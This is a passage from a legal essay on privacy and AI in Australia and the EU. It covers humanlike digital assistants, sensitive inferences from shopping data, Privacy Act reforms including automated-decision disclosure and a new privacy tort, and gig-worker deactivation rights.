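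Trust should not be the only goal, because a company could pursue it by making a product more charming. Richardson and three co-authors consider this danger in *The AI pretenders* (Paterson, Maker and colleagues, 2022), an article about digital assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. They object on two grounds to machines that pass for human. Misleading people treats them as a means to someone else's ends, which is close to the argument from dignity above. It may also lead people to reveal more than they should and to neglect precautions. A notice in the fine print is unlikely to help if everything else about the product seems human.

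The article, which appeared six months before ChatGPT, gives early results from the authors' survey of 1,000 Australians. Just over half used a digital assistant or smart speaker at least occasionally. Among those who did not, just under 30 per cent gave privacy as one of their reasons. Many users were uneasy too:

| Users' answers | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Moderately concerned | Almost one third |
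| Very or extremely concerned | Almost one quarter |
| Worried about the device overhearing, or about secret recording or unclear storage | Nearly 50% |
| Worried about lack of control over their recordings or other information | Just over 40% |
| Did not know whether they could change the privacy settings | 65.5% |
| Thought they could do nothing to change the settings | 11.1% |

More than three quarters of users (the last two rows) either did not know they could change their settings or believed they could not. Many people therefore worried about their assistant but kept using it without knowing how to limit what it collected. The analysis was still at an early stage, and the article does not break the answers down by age or device.

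Paterson and colleagues doubt that formal law alone can solve this, so they also look to design. An assistant could remind its owner to switch it off during private conversations, or to update its software and passwords. A "less natural or more clunky interface" might also keep people aware that they are talking to a machine. They suggest that less trust might be a good thing, because a user who stays a little wary is more likely to take precautions.

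The survey supports the reminders more than it supports making assistants clunkier. It found that people do not know their settings, and reminders could inform them. It did not compare humanlike assistants with more mechanical ones, and the authors acknowledge that researchers still know too little about how humanlike bots affect trust. A clumsier voice could also burden a blind person who relies on the assistant all day. The authors want companies to consult users about any such changes, which could reveal problems like this.

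The two articles are compatible if the aim is for people to trust a technology about as much as it deserves. COVIDSafe's users in New South Wales had reasonable grounds to accept its privacy protections but little reason to expect much benefit. An Alexa owner may enjoy the device's friendly voice but can't tell from it where the recordings go. Participation can help in both cases, as long as the people consulted get accurate information and are free to decide not to trust the product.

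Private law offers another way to protect people who trust someone with their information. Richardson's chapter "Trust, Confidence and Data Rights" appeared in *Data and Private Law* (2023), a collection on what fields such as contract and negligence can add to privacy statutes. The editors' *Introduction to data and private law* (2023) calls this use of private law "drastically under-explored". The woman on the Christmas card won in 1888 partly for breach of confidence. Such a claim requires neither a regulator nor a privacy statute, but people can bring one only after they discover the misuse.

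## Sensitive inferences and the reform of Australian privacy law

Breach of confidence suits a case like the Christmas card, where a business misuses something a customer gave it, but it fits less well when a company infers a private fact. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times Magazine* that a statistician at Target, an American retailer, had identified about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that together indicated whether a shopper was pregnant, even if she had not told the company.

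A sensitive inference is a sensitive fact about a person that software derives from other data. In *Artificial intelligence and sensitive inferences* (2022), Clifford, Richardson and Witzleb consider what such inferences mean for data protection laws. Many of these laws protect listed "sensitive" or "special" categories more strictly than other personal information. Richardson and her co-authors examine why these categories get extra protection and why the lists differ between countries. In their view, machine learning blurs the boundary between ordinary and sensitive data, which raises "important new questions for policymakers", according to the abstract published by CUHK Law, Witzleb's faculty.

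### A shopping basket under two laws

The Australian and EU lists overlap heavily. Both include health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and trade union membership. Australia adds criminal records, which the GDPR covers in a separate article. Neither list includes gender, income or debts.

Suppose an Australian supermarket with a loyalty scheme uses members' purchases to predict which of them are pregnant, as Target did with its customers. The receipts are ordinary personal information, because lotion and supplements reveal little by themselves. But the Privacy Act's definition of health information includes an opinion about someone's health, so a note that a named member is probably pregnant very likely counts as sensitive information, even if it is wrong.

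A company generally needs consent to collect sensitive information, but the Act does not expressly say whether it "collects" information that its own software generates. The regulator's guidance treats generating information as a form of collection. In February 2023 the federal government's review of the Act proposed that the Act say this expressly, and that it also state that sensitive information can be inferred from information that is not sensitive.

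In the EU, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data and other sensitive categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice interprets these categories broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner falls within Article 9 because it can reveal the official's sexual orientation. In October 2024 it ruled on a German pharmacy that sold through Amazon. It held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else, so the pharmacy's order records are sensitive before any software analyses them.

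Neither approach settles where to draw the line. If the stricter rules apply only once a company has recorded a sensitive prediction, it can avoid them by never recording one. Its software could send baby vouchers to anyone who shops like past pram buyers, without labelling anyone as pregnant. But if the rules apply to all data that could reveal something sensitive, they cover most receipts, and shoppers will face so many consent requests that they stop reading them.

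### Rules for the inference itself

Another approach is to regulate the inference and pay less attention to the category. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before relying on one, a company would have to explain three things:

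- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable. The supermarket's predictions could be quite accurate, so it might satisfy the third requirement but still fail the first two. The right would also help renters. A prediction that an applicant will pay late is not sensitive information under either law, but it is hard to verify and can keep someone from getting a home.

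The proposal's weakness is that "acceptable" is open to dispute, and the company writes the first justification itself. A regulator or court would have to be willing to reject bad ones. Even so, the proposal addresses a real gap. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI and the Right to Reasonable Algorithmic Inferences*, a project page on the same idea, describes EU law as "currently failing to protect us" from the risks of inferential analytics. That seems too harsh for health data after the 2022 and 2024 rulings, but fairer for predictions about creditworthiness or reliability.

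In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the view that there is little point in protecting particular categories of data because AI can infer "everything from everything". They think this view takes exaggerated claims about AI at face value. Developers often force a complicated human trait to fit whatever data they have, and a model said to infer personality from a photograph may not measure personality at all. Engelmann and Nissenbaum do accept that inferences weaken any law based only on types of data, so they would also consider who shares the information, who receives it and how they use it.

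Their first point applies less well to the supermarket, because pregnancy is a definite fact and shopping habits change with it. Their second point applies well. A shopper who tells a pharmacist that she is pregnant, to check that a medicine is safe, has no reason to object when the pharmacist uses the information. She might object strongly if a supermarket inferred her pregnancy to sell her nappies.

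Purpose also matters when the inference is meant to help people. *Using Public Data to Measure Diversity in Computer Science Research Communities* (2022), which Richardson wrote with Rachelle Bosua, Damian Clifford and others, treats such a project as a data governance problem. Conference programmes and staff pages are public, but they seldom state anyone's ethnicity. Researchers who guess it from names and photographs create sensitive information about people who never supplied it, and will get some wrong. A guess about gender carries similar risks but falls outside both lists. Using public data does not remove either problem.

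### Richardson's submissions on reform

The Australian government began its review of the Privacy Act in 2020. In 2021, Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) made a submission on AI and data, automated decisions, consent, disclosure, enforcement and design. Richardson was one of six contributors to the submission, which Adam Lodders prepared (CAIDE 2021). The government's discussion paper quoted the submission three times and cited it 37 times, and CAIDE was invited to write another. The citations show that officials used the submission, but not that they agreed with it.

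The review's final report made 116 proposals. It recommended that privacy policies disclose what personal information organisations use in automated decisions and what kinds of decisions they automate. It also proposed a right to request meaningful information about how an organisation makes such decisions. The government agreed to these measures in September 2023, but of these, its 2024 bill included only the disclosure rule.

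A Senate committee then held an inquiry into the bill. Witzleb, Richardson and Clifford made Submission 12, with two attachments, according to the Parliament of Australia's list of submissions. CUHK Law's *Prof. Normann Witzleb* also lists the three as editors of a forthcoming handbook on privacy and confidentiality in media law.

In November 2024, the committee's report, *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), recommended at least 60 days of public consultation on a planned code for children's online privacy. Parliament adopted this recommendation and also expressly allowed the regulator to consult children about the code. It did not require consultation with people affected by automated systems.

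### What organisations must disclose

The disclosure rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (2024), it applies when three conditions are met:

1. An organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
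3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation's privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions they make on their own, and what kinds they help people to make. The rule applies whether the effect on the person is good or bad, and refusing or failing to decide also counts as a decision. The Act's examples include decisions about statutory benefits, contractual rights and access to significant services. The rule covers decisions made after it takes effect, even if the organisation installed the software years earlier.

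The program's decision to block the driver's account after several slow trips through roadworks meets all three conditions. The program made the decision itself, used the driver's trip records, and affected the driver's rights under a contract. The platform's policy would therefore have to include a statement like "we use trip and location data to suspend accounts automatically".

The driver would not learn from that sentence that trip length caused the block, or even that this particular block was automatic. The platform would not have to reconsider the decision or let the driver speak to anyone. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, would give the driver a right to argue their case to a person and contest the decision.

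The Australian rule is wider than Article 22 in one respect. Even if an employee approves each block that the software proposes, the platform must disclose the practice, because what the software does is substantially and directly related to the decision. A platform therefore cannot avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer. The same wording should cover the rental platform that ranks applicants for a letting agent.

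The regulator has begun to prepare organisations for the rule, publishing *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (OAIC, 2026) on 30 September. An organisation that leaves out the required information risks a civil penalty, and the 2024 Act also gave the regulator quicker ways to deal with lesser breaches. OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices under these powers.

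### The driver's rights under workplace law

Australian workplace law gives the driver considerably more protection than the Privacy Act does. Since February 2025, many gig workers who are not employees have been able to challenge an unfair "deactivation" (loss of access to a platform) in the Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that decided the sawmill worker's fingerprint case. A worker must usually have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months and earn less than a set amount. Under a government code, platforms should give a warning, reasons and a chance to respond. The Commission can order a platform to restore access.

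An experienced driver could therefore explain the roadworks and, if the platform still refused to lift the block, take the case to the Commission, but a driver in the first few months of work could not. A suspension of only a few days may also fall outside the scheme.

This reverses the position that Clifford, Goldenfein, Jiménez and Richardson described in Europe, where gig workers turned to data protection because labour law often excluded them. Australia has brought many gig workers into labour law and left its privacy law with a duty to disclose. The labour law protections help drivers, but not renters, borrowers or anyone else whom software assesses outside work. That is a good reason to support the general right that the four authors propose.

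People can ask a court to review many decisions by federal agencies, but usually not those of a private company. Automation can make review difficult even in cases against the government. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on a tax debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had made no decision to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. On that reasoning, a person may have trouble challenging a fully automated decision because, legally, there is no decision to challenge. Parliament can avoid this problem by legislating that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, as it has in some statutes.

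### Disclosure or stronger rights

Businesses have a reasonable argument for a rule limited to disclosure. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that the rule extends beyond AI and may apply to ordinary software even where a person makes the final decision. An equally broad right to human review could cover every loan application that passes through a scoring tool, which would be expensive. Disclosure costs much less, and companies can do it without revealing details that would help fraudsters.

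Journalists, unions and regulators, as well as the person affected, could use published policies as a starting point when looking for automated systems in companies and federal agencies. But an organisation only has to describe "kinds" of information and decisions, so a policy may satisfy the rule and still be too vague to help them much.

Cost is a weaker argument against the review's proposed right to information. An organisation would have to answer only the people who asked, and it should already know roughly how its own system works. The suspended driver could at least find out that trip length mattered. Since the government had accepted this proposal, its absence from the 2024 Act is hard to justify by cost alone.

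Civil society groups wanted changes to the foundations of the Act as well. In its *Submission*, Digital Rights Watch accepted the bill as "a good first step" but considered Australian privacy law "decades behind other nations". It regretted that the bill did not update the definition of personal information, require organisations to handle data fairly and reasonably, or end the small business exemption. For a renter who deals with a small agency, ending the exemption might matter more than any new right, because rights under the Act are of little use against a business it does not cover.

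### The privacy tort and the second round of reform

Richardson had also advised on the 2024 Act's other main reform, the right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which has been in force since 10 June 2025. A person can sue over an intrusion into their private life or the misuse of information about them. They must show that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, that the invasion was serious and either intentional or reckless, and that the public interest in their privacy outweighs any competing public interest. They do not have to prove damage.

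The new tort could apply to the supermarket. Misuse includes collecting and using information, and a court may consider whether the information concerns health. A shopper could sue even over a mistaken prediction, because the information need not be true. The claim would be strongest if the supermarket had posted baby vouchers to a shared home and a relative had guessed the reason, and much weaker if the software had only changed which adverts the shopper saw.

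Someone who discovers a hidden inference four years after it was made may be too late to sue. An adult must normally sue within one year of learning about the invasion of privacy and within three years of when it happened, although a court can sometimes allow more time. The tort is also unlikely to help the suspended driver, who can hardly expect the platform not to look at trip times and whose complaint is about the decision rather than privacy.

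The second round of reform is still a draft, the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill, which the government released on 31 August 2026. According to the Attorney-General's portfolio in *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the bill includes a right to have personal information erased and a "fair and reasonable test" for how companies handle it. The test is meant to stop companies from collecting more than they need, or using information "for purposes Australians would never expect". In *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, Ford considers the reform agenda much broader than public debate about smart glasses and erasure had suggested.

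Public comment closed on 18 September. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) reports about 900 written submissions over the whole reform process and describes the bill as subject to further government consideration. The government has also been slow to finish the first round of reform. According to the department, the government tabled its response to the Senate committee's 2024 report only on 7 May 2026, well over a year after the first-round bill became law.

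A fair and reasonable test could deal with sensitive inferences better than a longer list of categories. The result would depend on whether shoppers would expect a supermarket to look for signs of pregnancy in their receipts, even if the software never recorded the word "pregnant". Engelmann and Nissenbaum recommend a similar approach. The test would help the renter less, because applicants expect letting agents to compare them. A ranking could therefore be a fair use of their information even if it placed a good tenant sixth and the tenant had no right to ask why.
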